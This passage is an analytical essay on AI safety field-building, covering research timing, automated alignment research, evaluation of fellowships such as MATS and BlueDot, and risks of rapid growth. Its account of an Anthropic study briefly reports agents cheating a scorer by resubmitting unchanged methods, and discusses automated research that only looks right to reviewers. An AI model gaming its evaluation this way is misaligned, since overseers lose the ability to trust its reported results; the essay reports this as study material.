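Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some kinds of work are worth more early and others late, whereas a flat discount rate treats all kinds alike.

His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on a particular AI safety problem may find that it was the wrong problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy.

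Four considerations favour working sooner. Course setting means finding out whether current efforts point in the wrong direction, and a correction helps more the earlier it comes. Self-improvement, such as education or making an organisation run better, brings benefits for longer when done early. Growth includes investing money and attracting people, and Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth means that some stages of research must follow one another, so they need an early start. Ord was least certain about the last, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

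Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much. Together, these guesses imply a hundredfold difference between kinds of work done in the same year. He made an exception for early research that helps people decide which risks are real or makes the subject respectable enough to attract academics, but he valued it mainly for those effects.

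These are guesses, and they assume that most of the risk is decades away. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert put an even chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040, and the median leading researcher put it at 2050. He concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, and recommended a decade of course setting, self-improvement and growth, followed by more direct research. That decade has passed, so even on his original dates the balance should now be moving towards research, and many people expect advanced AI much sooner than he did. 80,000 Hours refocused its work on AI in 2025 because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible.

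The table shows how a nearer deadline changes the ten-year example. It keeps the 10% departure rate and assumes that research counts fully until the deadline and not at all afterwards.

| Years until the deadline | Ready now, would never have entered | Needs two years of training, would never have entered | Ready now, would have come two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
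| 3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

When the deadline moves from ten years to three, a recruit who is ready contributes about 60% fewer researcher-years, and one who needs two years of training contributes over 80% fewer. Getting someone to start two years earlier becomes worth twice as much. With ten years left, a ready recruit who would never otherwise have joined adds eight times as much as one who would have joined two years later anyway. With three years left, they add only 1.6 times as much, and whether the recruit is ready matters more. This is another reason to prefer experienced people, as employers already do.

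Nobody knows when research will stop mattering. A 20% chance of this each year gives future years the same weights as the Center's 20% discount, and implies an even chance that it happens within about three years. With a 10% yearly chance, it takes between six and seven years to reach even odds. Anyone who wants to justify a steep discount by short deadlines alone can check whether they believe the forecast it implies.

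A nearby deadline also leaves less time for growth to produce benefits, and it weakens nearsightedness as a reason to wait, because researchers can already study systems fairly similar to the ones that worry them.

### Do AI systems add to human work or multiply it?

Before advanced AI ends the value of safety research, it may change that value by doing much of the research itself. People in the field sometimes say that most of the work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before or during the arrival of very capable systems, and that present work matters little. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a LessWrong essay, argues that whether they are right depends on how human and machine work combine.

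In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people become supervisors of AI researchers, and progress depends on how well they can direct and judge the AIs' work. Research done now is then valuable partly because it gives people the understanding they will need later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people contribute 1,000 units of research and machines 99,000. Under the additive model, 1% more human work adds 10 units, or 0.01% of the total. If output is instead proportional to human understanding multiplied by machine effort, and reaches the same 100,000 units, 1% more understanding adds 1,000. In an intermediate case, 1% more understanding could raise output by only 0.1%, which is 100 units, or ten times the additive figure.

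One reader replied that expert supervision would not be the bottleneck for long, and that a harder constraint would be whether people could safely use the most powerful models at all. The reader therefore favored working now on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check, because it would help with every research problem instead of one. The essay's author answered that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe that oversight is supposed to reduce, and that measuring it would require the scientific progress the reader wanted to postpone. Another reader suggested three priorities for human work before crunch time: what people need in order to use AI researchers safely, problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as conceptual work and policy, and problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones that AI can speed up.

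Both positions in that exchange allow for valuable human work now, but they imply recruiting different people. The multiplicative model also gives no reason to increase headcount for its own sake, because a thousand newcomers who can't tell good machine research from bad would leave human understanding roughly where it was.

### Anthropic's experiment

The best recent evidence on research done by AI comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). It tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

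For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the original model and a perfect result. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

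The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. The top methods also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Most of the gains remained in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. Those figures compare the best result of a long search with an average. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%.

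Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The people could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winning method is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues add that the participants may not have been the strongest researchers, and that people at leading AI companies might have had more time and resources. They read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

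An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while each researcher was paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though this leaves out computing for the training runs and the labour of preparing the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference, which counts against the view that AI researchers currently need expert supervisors for this kind of task. But every run began with a survey of published research, most of which people presumably wrote. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. A single run is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with their finding that 98% of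 the methods for sycophancy built on one published technique. Past human research therefore seems to make the agents more productive.

In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the main study's 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that agents also outperformed people on another measurable problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

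### Research that nobody can easily score

Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, and they warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much of the research that matters is hard to supervise. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a test on today's model implies about a much more capable one.

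Another is combining evidence. Suppose that five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. If they share a mistaken assumption, all five could miss it as often as one time in five. Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to be harder to notice when AIs do the research, because copies of the same model share their training and because training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers. The final safety assessment could then be badly overconfident even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

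They expect people to set targets and judge the evidence in the early stages of automation, and later to act more like a funding body that evaluates its grantees. More reviewers won't help if they all share a blind spot. On this argument, recruits who can find ways to check hard research are more valuable than recruits who can propose and run another training experiment, which agents now do for $4 an hour. Cheap agents may also raise the value of people who build good benchmarks, since each benchmark gives many agents something to work on.

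The value of a career's late years therefore depends on what the recruit will be doing in them. In the ten-year example, suppose AI systems take over much of the field's work after the third year. Each later researcher-year might be worth 0.1 if the systems can do the recruit's work, but 2 if the recruit makes the systems' work more useful.

| Value of each researcher-year after the third | Recruit who would never have entered | Recruit who would have come two years later |
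|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10.3 | −0.1 |

The last figure is slightly negative because the early entrant is more likely to have left before the most valuable years. It excludes any benefit from what they learn by starting sooner. If two extra years of experience made them 10% more productive from the fourth year on, the loss of 0.1 would become a gain of 0.7.

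## Do AI safety training programmes add people who would not have come anyway?

How much a recruit's career adds to the field depends heavily on whether they would have entered it without help. Training programmes are well placed to find out, because they receive thousands of applications and keep a record of the people they reject. They have published a lot about what their graduates do afterwards, but almost nothing about what rejected applicants went on to do.

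### Courses, bootcamps and fellowships

Introductory courses such as BlueDot Impact's are usually part-time and online, and explain the main risks and research topics. Bootcamps are short, full-time and practical. ML4Good runs eight-day bootcamps and accepts about 20 of the 130 to 150 people who apply for each one. ARENA's bootcamp lasts four weeks and is far more technical. In a survey by ARENA, its 33 participants estimated that learning the same material elsewhere would have taken 10.2 weeks, so the bootcamp may have saved each of them about six weeks.

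At AI Safety Camp, small teams work on a project part-time and online for about three months. The project leaders don't have to be established researchers, so the camp can take people that more selective programmes have no mentor for.

Mentored fellowships pair each participant with an experienced researcher. MATS now runs for 12 weeks, and its fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding. The large AI companies also run fellowships. According to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, Anthropic's lasts four months and pays American fellows $3,850 a week, with about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow, excluding staff time. By comparison, an ML4Good bootcamp costs about €1,500 per participant.

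Anthropic says that more than 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers or other public work. But fellows are paid to produce such work. OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark or dataset from everyone in its new fellowship, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). A funder can infer from a high rate of output that the fellows did their job, but they might have done similar work elsewhere.

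### What participants think would have happened

BlueDot followed up the people who took its AI alignment course in 2022. Two years later, 123 of them, or 37%, worked roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. Based on their survey answers and the career plans they had given in 2022, BlueDot estimated that 20 would not otherwise have been working on AI safety. It believes it helped another 85 to find good opportunities or do better work.

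BlueDot estimates that only 20 of the 123 careers, about one in six, were additions to the field. That is more than the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot's graduates in general. The plans from 2022 make the estimate more credible than memory alone would, because nobody could change them later to fit what happened. But the rest of the estimate depends on people's own judgement of what influenced them, and some of the 20 might have entered the field after 2024 anyway.

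MATS asked fellows a similar question at the start of its winter 2023–24 programme: what would they most likely have been doing that winter if MATS did not exist? More than a third expected to be doing alignment research anyway, 24% on their own and 13% with a mentor. Another 21% expected to be working at a technology company on something else, and 13% expected to be taking classes. These answers cover only that winter. Someone with a job at a technology company might have switched to safety a year later, and someone doing independent research might have run out of money and left.

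A later MATS survey had a more impressive result. Of the 72 alumni who responded (46% of those contacted), 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But someone who wrote a paper through MATS might have joined the field anyway and written a different one. The result also doesn't show how many alumni now work on alignment. Because more than half of the alumni contacted didn't respond, the share among all of them could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. "Possibly" could also mean anything from a remote chance to even odds.

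In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen are probably the most likely to enter the field without a programme. But when MATS asked some alumni to explain similar answers in another survey, they mentioned savings, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food. Someone who could afford three unpaid months might still not have found a mentor and a job alone.

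The newest survey, from 2025, does not give a usable figure for where alumni work. It had 123 respondents, 106 of whom appear in the unsigned analysis of MATS's records. Adding up its results by cohort puts 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three quarters would have to be at both. That would require nearly all of them to work on company safety teams. The written conclusions also give a much lower range for safety organisations, 50 to 80% or more, so some of the data are probably miscoded. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

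The answers about how MATS had helped are more useful. Respondents named better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Skills make someone better at whatever job they get, but a CV or a reference may only help them get a job ahead of someone who would have done it equally well.

### One career, several programmes

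Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, rather than relying on survey answers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that around 80% still work in AI safety, but describes this as more directional than conclusive. Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work, and the dataset includes people who were still in a fellowship. The profiles also can't show how many would have entered the field without a fellowship, and Clay has asked for help in estimating this.

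A funder cannot simply add up the successes that different programmes report, because about one person in five in the data had done at least one other fellowship, and each programme can count that person's career as its own. The same applies to organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* lists two Apollo founders and four other Apollo jobs among the positions its alumni have taken. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a funder who credited each with the whole of Apollo would count it twice.

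### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship. At least $70 million had gone into programmes like these.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
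| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Some of the most impressive figures come from recruitment posts and appeals for donations. LASR Labs says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot says 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but does not say what counts as impactful or how many graduates it has.

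The auditor proposes two tests for whether a graduate who finds a job has made the field larger. The graduate must be someone who would not otherwise have entered the field, and the employer must have been unable to fill the post with someone equally good. Suppose 100 graduates find jobs and 30 of them would not otherwise have entered. If employers could have filled 12 of those 30 posts with equally good people, only 18 graduates pass both tests.

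The tests are slightly too strict, because they don't count earlier starts or the chance that the person who missed out on a post finds another in the field. But a programme that advertises 100 placements should be able to estimate how many went to people who would not otherwise have joined the field, how many went to people who would have joined later, and how many only replaced someone else who would have filled the post.

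Asking participants can help only with the first test, because they rarely know who else the employer might have hired. 80,000 Hours came closest to the second test when it reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it was not otherwise considering. Even then, the organisation's next choice might have been just as good. The auditor suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The answers should differ by role, since junior researchers are much easier to replace than experienced managers.

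One reader pointed out that programmes also save employers the work of finding and assessing candidates. The auditor agreed that this is a benefit even when a programme adds nobody to the field. Hiring managers could estimate what it would have cost them to find the same person without the programme.

### The price of one more researcher

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research, a consultancy, first estimated that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it spent. But Arb warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who appeared to move into research because of the camp might have done so anyway. If only a quarter of them needed the camp, each additional researcher cost $48,000 to $120,000, which is still less than the stipend and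 computing for one Anthropic fellow.

Critics doubted that a firm paid by the camp would publish a damning verdict. They also objected to counting researchers at all, because a few people may produce most of the valuable work. Someone who had attended both programmes found MATS more useful, but guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much. If that guess is right, MATS is better value only if it does more than about 50 times as much good, and neither programme has the data to show whether it does.

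Past results may not predict how the next camp will do. A grantmaker who had been happy with grants to the early camps recommended against funding a later one because the project leaders seemed much weaker. A former participant, who thought there was a good chance they would never have become a safety researcher without the camp, saw no decline in the current projects. An average over all the camps can't show whether the later projects were worse.

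The cost of expanding a programme can differ greatly from its average cost. For its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp asked for $40,000 to host 25 projects, $70,000 to host 35, or $300,000 to host 40 and pay stipends. The first extra $30,000 pays for ten more projects, but the next $230,000 pays for only five because most of it goes to participants. Stipends add researchers only to the extent that recipients could not have taken part unpaid, and the camp does limit stipends to people who say the money would help. MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which allowed it to take about 18 more people. It heard of one person whom the lower rate had put off, but a survey of alumni could not include anyone who had stayed away for that reason.

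AI Safety Camp also says that the field's main shortages have moved from training to salaries and management. If so, the cost of an additional researcher should include the cost of creating a job for them.

ML4Good, which was not among the 17, published its own assessment in 2026 after reading the audit. It reported a response rate, tried to estimate outcomes for people who did not respond, and included the full cost of each outcome. It and chose its outcome measures before surveying its alumni, though not before the bootcamps. But the assessment has no comparison group. A bootcamp costs about €30,000, so one additional researcher costs about €30,000 if every bootcamp produces one, and about €120,000 if only one in four does. With 20 participants per bootcamp, those rates are 5% and about 1% of participants, a difference too small for an alumni survey to detect reliably.

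### Rejected applicants as a comparison group

A programme can make a rough comparison with little effort by surveying applicants it rejected. Future Academy, a programme designed to engage people in effective altruism, surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants. Of the 14 who replied, 10 had done nothing similar instead. On the programme's final measure, the rejected applicants scored 40% lower than those it had admitted. But Future Academy had admitted the people it thought most promising, so some of this gap probably existed before the programme began.

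Regression discontinuity can remove that advantage by comparing people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it, who should be nearly the same apart from their place in the programme. Suppose a programme scores each applicant, admits everyone with 70 or more, and checks 18 months later how many applicants work full-time on AI safety. The numbers in this example are invented, with 100 applicants in each score band.

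| Score | Admitted | Working on AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | No | 16% |
| 60–64 | No | 20% |
| 65–69 | No | 24% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 40% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 44% |
| 80–84 | Yes | 48% |

On average, 44% of those admitted work on AI safety, compared with 20% of those rejected. But among those rejected, the share rises by four percentage points per band. If that trend had continued, 28% of the 70–74 band would have found such work without the programme. The actual figure is 40%, so the programme's effect at the cutoff is 12 points, half the 24-point difference in averages.

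The auditor recommends this design because programmes already have the scores, and much of the outcome data is public, such as jobs on LinkedIn and papers in conference proceedings. But past applicants provided their data for selection, so programmes would need their consent or another legal basis to use it for this study. A commenter added that programmes should publish their definitions and planned analysis before looking at the results. Whoever decides which applicants count as working on AI safety should also not know who got in.

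### Too few people near the cutoff

The most serious problem is the small number of applicants near the cutoff. With 30 people on each side, an estimate of the 12-point effect would have a margin of error of about 24 points, so finding no clear effect would be very weak evidence that the programme didn't work. With 300 on each side, the margin would be about 7.5 points. Some programmes admit only 12 to 16 people at a time, so several would have to combine their records.

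Someone who had assessed hundreds of applicants objected that cutoffs are not always arbitrary. ML4Good, for example, might admit only the 15 people who meet a fixed standard even if it has room for 25. Comparing applicants just above and just below the standard can still work, because it requires only that the two groups are alike. The same assessor expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates. The comparison would fail if assessors raised the scores of borderline applicants they liked.

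It is also harder to apply when a programme does not admit people by score alone. In 2026, MATS cut about 2,200 applicants to about 600, mainly by score, and mentors then ranked the ones they wanted. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that mentors almost never ranked anyone below the cutoff but rarely ranked the people just above it either, so crossing it hardly changed anyone's chance of a place. However, MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked 8 of 14 applicants who had missed the cutoff but advanced by another route.

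For each mentor, MATS could instead compare the last person offered a place with the first person on the mentor's waiting list. It has about 100 mentors per cohort and three cohorts a year. If each mentor had a suitable pair, a year would give about 300 pairs, enough to reduce the margin of error to about 7.5 points.

Rejected applicants also try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the applicants in 2026, about 26%, had applied before. Some will eventually get in, and others will join a different fellowship. Comparing participants with rejected applicants therefore measures what one programme adds while the others exist. If ten similar programmes each reject people whom another accepts, each might seem to add nothing, even though closing all ten would make the field smaller.

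### The strongest applicants

The assessor's larger objection was that comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff leaves out the people who matter most. In a group of 15, the best three may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and those three were never close to being rejected. The auditor replied that such people are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make more difference to borderline applicants.

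Whether a programme adds more by admitting strong or borderline applicants depends on how much more research the strong ones would produce and how much more likely they are to enter the field anyway. If a strong applicant would produce 10 units of research a year and has a 90% chance of entering anyway, admitting them adds an expected 1 unit a year. Admitting a borderline applicant who would produce 1 unit a year and has a 30% chance of entering anyway adds 0.7. But if the strong applicant's chance is 95%, admitting them adds only 0.5 units a year, less than admitting the borderline applicant.

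This changes if the programme also gets everyone who would have entered anyway to start a year earlier. The strong applicant then adds a further 9 expected units in that year, and the borderline applicant adds a further 0.3. The auditor's reply is therefore reasonable for a programme that aims to bring in new people, but much weaker for one that aims to speed up careers.

### Speed, mentors and unpublished evaluations

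Ryan Kidd, who helps to lead MATS, said its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as quickly as possible, and that it does not need to be the only reason an employer hires them. MATS picks the strongest applicants it can find, and he assumes that they would go straight to a job if they had a better offer. The auditor answered that speed is easier to test, since programmes can compare how long admitted and rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field. MATS's published survey results on speed are about papers rather than jobs. In the survey of 72 alumni, 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

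Other readers suggested that MATS choose one cohort at random from its best applicants. Kidd objected that the mentors are volunteers, are harder to find than good fellows, and choose their own fellows. He expects AGI within a few years and thinks even slightly weaker fellows could waste time that the best mentors can't spare. The most important results, such as new organisations and senior jobs, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

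These are good reasons not to hold a lottery among all applicants, but they don't apply to a study of past cohorts. No mentor would have to accept anyone, and for earlier cohorts the 18 months are already over. Even a lottery might be acceptable if it included only applicants mentors could not choose between and everyone knew the rules in advance.

The programmes can do harm because they use mentors' time as well as money. In the winter 2023–24 programme, 95% of mentors said that an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. If a fellow would have entered the field anyway, and learns little from a mentor whose own work suffers, the programme has reduced the amount of research done. Another reader thought that the programmes obviously work, or at least do no harm, and should spend their money on improving instead of measuring. That view overlooks the research that mentors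 gave up, which a full evaluation should subtract.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, one of MATS's funders, had done several detailed but unpublished evaluations of MATS. He thought these might be better than an outside evaluation, because judging a programme's effect requires detailed knowledge of the research. People in the field disagree about whether even well-known techniques have made AI safer, and nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk. His critics answered that choosing between grants is a different task from measuring what a programme caused, and that outsiders cannot check an unpublished evaluation. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better still, and said he would fund one himself if that were not a conflict of interest.

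Research is hard to judge, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for a programme's total benefit. This matters much less for the missing comparisons with rejected applicants, because anyone can observe whether and when those applicants entered the field without judging their work.

No programme seems to have published such a comparison since the audit. MATS is working on a new impact analysis, and ML4Good aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

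## Can growth leave a small field worse off?

A recruit who adds little still leaves the field slightly better off. Growth does harm only when a newcomer sets others back by more than they contribute, for instance by speeding up the technology the field is trying to make safe.

Some of these costs depend on how many people the field has, so slower growth only postpones them. Others depend on how quickly people arrive. If a field grows by a constant percentage every year and nobody leaves, then

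share of members with less than two years' experience = 1 − 1/(1 + g)²

where g is the yearly growth rate. The size of the field doesn't appear in the formula.

| Growth per year | Members with less than one year's experience | Less than two years |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 15% | 27% |
| 40% | 29% | 49% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 200% | 67% | 89% |

The top two rows are the plausible range for AI safety organisations as a whole, but parts of the field are growing much faster. In a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while MATS and the non-profit FAR.AI were doubling. He believed that one person on the Anthropic team had 18 people reporting to them.

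### Trainees who go on to make AI more capable

Capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, uses many of the same skills as safety research. A fellow who learns to train language models can later take a better-paid job building stronger ones.

Estimates of how many go on to work on capabilities vary widely. In MATS's 2024 survey of 72 alumni, one person (1.4%) said they did. A correction lists two more, who answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities, though one of them combined this with alignment work. Alumni who had left safety also had less reason to answer, so the survey may undercount them.

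The person who compiled the dataset of 647 fellows estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, though not necessarily in capabilities research. Someone at MATS has since said that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. MATS reports 446 fellows so far and says about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. The MATS figures imply that about 45 alumni, or one in ten, work on capabilities, seven times the share in the survey.

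Whether one in ten is too many depends on how much harm each of them does. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive after 50,000 more researcher-years of capabilities work, and that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. Dangerous AI is then five years away. One more safety researcher adds 5 researcher-years of safety work before it arrives. One more capabilities researcher brings it forward by 0.0005 years, or about four hours, which takes half a researcher-year from the work of the 1,000 safety researchers. One recruit to safety therefore offsets ten recruits to capabilities, because the safety field is a tenth the size of the capabilities field.

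In 2023, MATS estimated that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, and someone at MATS later put the number closer to 100. By any of these estimates, the programme does far more good than harm if eight fellows work on safety for every one who works on capabilities.

The weakness of the estimates is that they treat alumni who work on capabilities as "typical" capabilities researchers. MATS reasoned partly that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, but its alumni on a pretraining team do not. In the example, one alumnus in capabilities would have to speed up progress as much as 80 average researchers to cancel out eight in safety. That seems unlikely for anyone but a few exceptional people. If new safety researchers achieved only a tenth as much as existing ones, the number would fall from 80 to 8.

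MATS also argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the median fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject. It paid less than an industry internship, partly to deter people with no particular interest in safety. If a fellow who joins a capabilities team would have done so without the programme, the programme didn't cause that loss. By the same reasoning, it deserves no credit for fellows who would have entered safety anyway.

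A more serious charge is that early concern about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One participant in a 2026 debate thought that, if those companies are counted among its effects, field-building has probably done much more harm than good. Others replied that the same efforts produced most of the people and ideas now available for dealing with the risk. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without those efforts. But so much money and talent now enter AI for other reasons that one more safety recruit is unlikely to speed up AI development much.

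### Safety research that helps sell AI

Researchers who never leave safety may still make AI more capable. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it to steer models, but it also made them useful enough to sell and helped start the chatbot boom. Kidd was unsure whether the work had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. He thought somebody else would soon have done it, and that the boom had helped the safety field grow.

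*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes a similar argument about research inside the AI companies. Methods for inspecting and aligning models help the companies turn those models into products, and a paper on a dangerous ability may inspire someone to build it.

Safety research could raise the risk by making a company willing to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company releases a system only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. Without safety research the chance is 10%, so the company doesn't release it. Research lowers the chance to 1%, and the company releases it. The world now faces a 1% risk from the system instead of none, even though the system is ten times safer. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. When several companies compete, the second case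 is probably more common, but the first is worse if the company underestimates the remaining danger.

Slower recruitment does not solve either problem. If one trainee in ten goes into capabilities work, halving the number of trainees halves the gain as well as the loss. Programmes can do more by changing whom they admit and which jobs they encourage people to take.

### Safety staff inside the companies

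Many trainees join the companies' safety teams, and people in the field disagree about whether that does good. *Ten people on the inside* argues that even ten thoughtful safety staff with a small budget could substantially reduce the risk from a careless AI company. People outside the company, who would greatly outnumber them, could help by developing methods for the ten to use.

One critic replied that this greatly overestimates how much influence such staff would have at a company in a hurry. Another opponent of working at these companies warned that confidentiality agreements could stop researchers from sharing important discoveries. But a Google DeepMind employee, who admitted to being biased, pointed out that some alignment research requires direct access to the most advanced models.

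The argument for ten people also gets weaker as a team grows. One defender of staying at the companies made an exception for Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable safety methods into practice, so one more would add much less. A recruit who wants to reduce risk from the inside may therefore do the most good at the company with the fewest safety staff, provided its managers allow the recruit to make changes.

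### Newcomers who know less

Critics also worry that a growing field will fill with people who have learned a simplified version of its ideas or who defer too much to their mentors. In 2023, MATS said it required each fellow, a month into the in-person programme, to write a research plan explaining the threat they were addressing and how their project would help.

An attendee of the 2023 and 2025 summer cohorts thought that few participants in either were deeply worried about extinction. One critic claimed that half the participants could not explain, by the end, why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The attendee considered this only somewhat true, and acknowledged that coding scores and mentors' feedback had improved over the years.

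An engineer can build good research tools without worrying about extinction. But motivation may matter more after a fellowship, when the fellow has to choose between a safety job and a better-paid one in capabilities.

The same participant remembered more very impressive people in 2023, and also more very weak ones. A more even cohort can produce less research in total. If one person in a cohort of ten produces 10 units of research and the other nine produce 0.5 each, the total is 14.5, compared with 12 for ten people who each produce 1.2. One person's memory of two cohorts is poor evidence that MATS has given up some exceptional researchers for a more even cohort, but rising average test scores wouldn't rule that out.

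Researchers can also crowd into a few popular topics. A participant in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort said that between a third and a half of its projects were on mechanistic interpretability. Suppose 60 researchers work on six equally promising agendas, and β is 0.7 within each. If 30 people work on one agenda and six on each of the others, total output is only 6% lower than with ten on each. If the popular agenda then turns out to be worthless, output is 30% lower than with an even split. The main danger of crowding is therefore that many people may choose the same bad agenda. The participant said that MATS had since moved away from this concentration, so a programme can correct it without shrinking.

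The table of growth rates suggests that shortages of experience and supervision come mostly from growing too fast. Slower growth gives newcomers time to learn before they have to teach others. It may do less to keep attention from concentrating, since Chu and Evans found that citations gather around famous papers as a field gets larger.

### One person's misconduct

Outsiders often judge a small field by its most visible members. Suppose each member has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious scandal each year. The chance of at least one scandal in a year is about 1% with 100 members, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

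That is a weak reason to stay small, because the expected loss from one more member is low. If a scandal sets everyone in a field of 1,000 back by a tenth of a year's work, the field loses 100 researcher-years. The newcomer's 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it is then an expected loss of 0.01 researcher-years a year, or 0.1 in a field of 10,000 if everyone there loses as much. For somebody with a 1 in 100 chance, the expected loss in a field of 1,000 is one researcher-year a year, so that person has to contribute more than an average researcher to leave the field better off.

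The best-known case of such harm involves Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal counts his actions among the substantial harms connected with groups that work on catastrophic risks. She also warns that field-building can misrepresent important ideas to the public, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, and give power to people who make the field worse. Her best guess is that the benefits have outweighed these harms, but she deliberately leaves the detailed argument out of the essay.

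Bankman-Fried did damage because he was rich and prominent, so his case is weak evidence about the risk from another junior researcher. Slower growth might give people longer to get to know each other, but independent checks on those who control money and speak for the field would address the danger more directly.

### People who prepare for jobs they don't get

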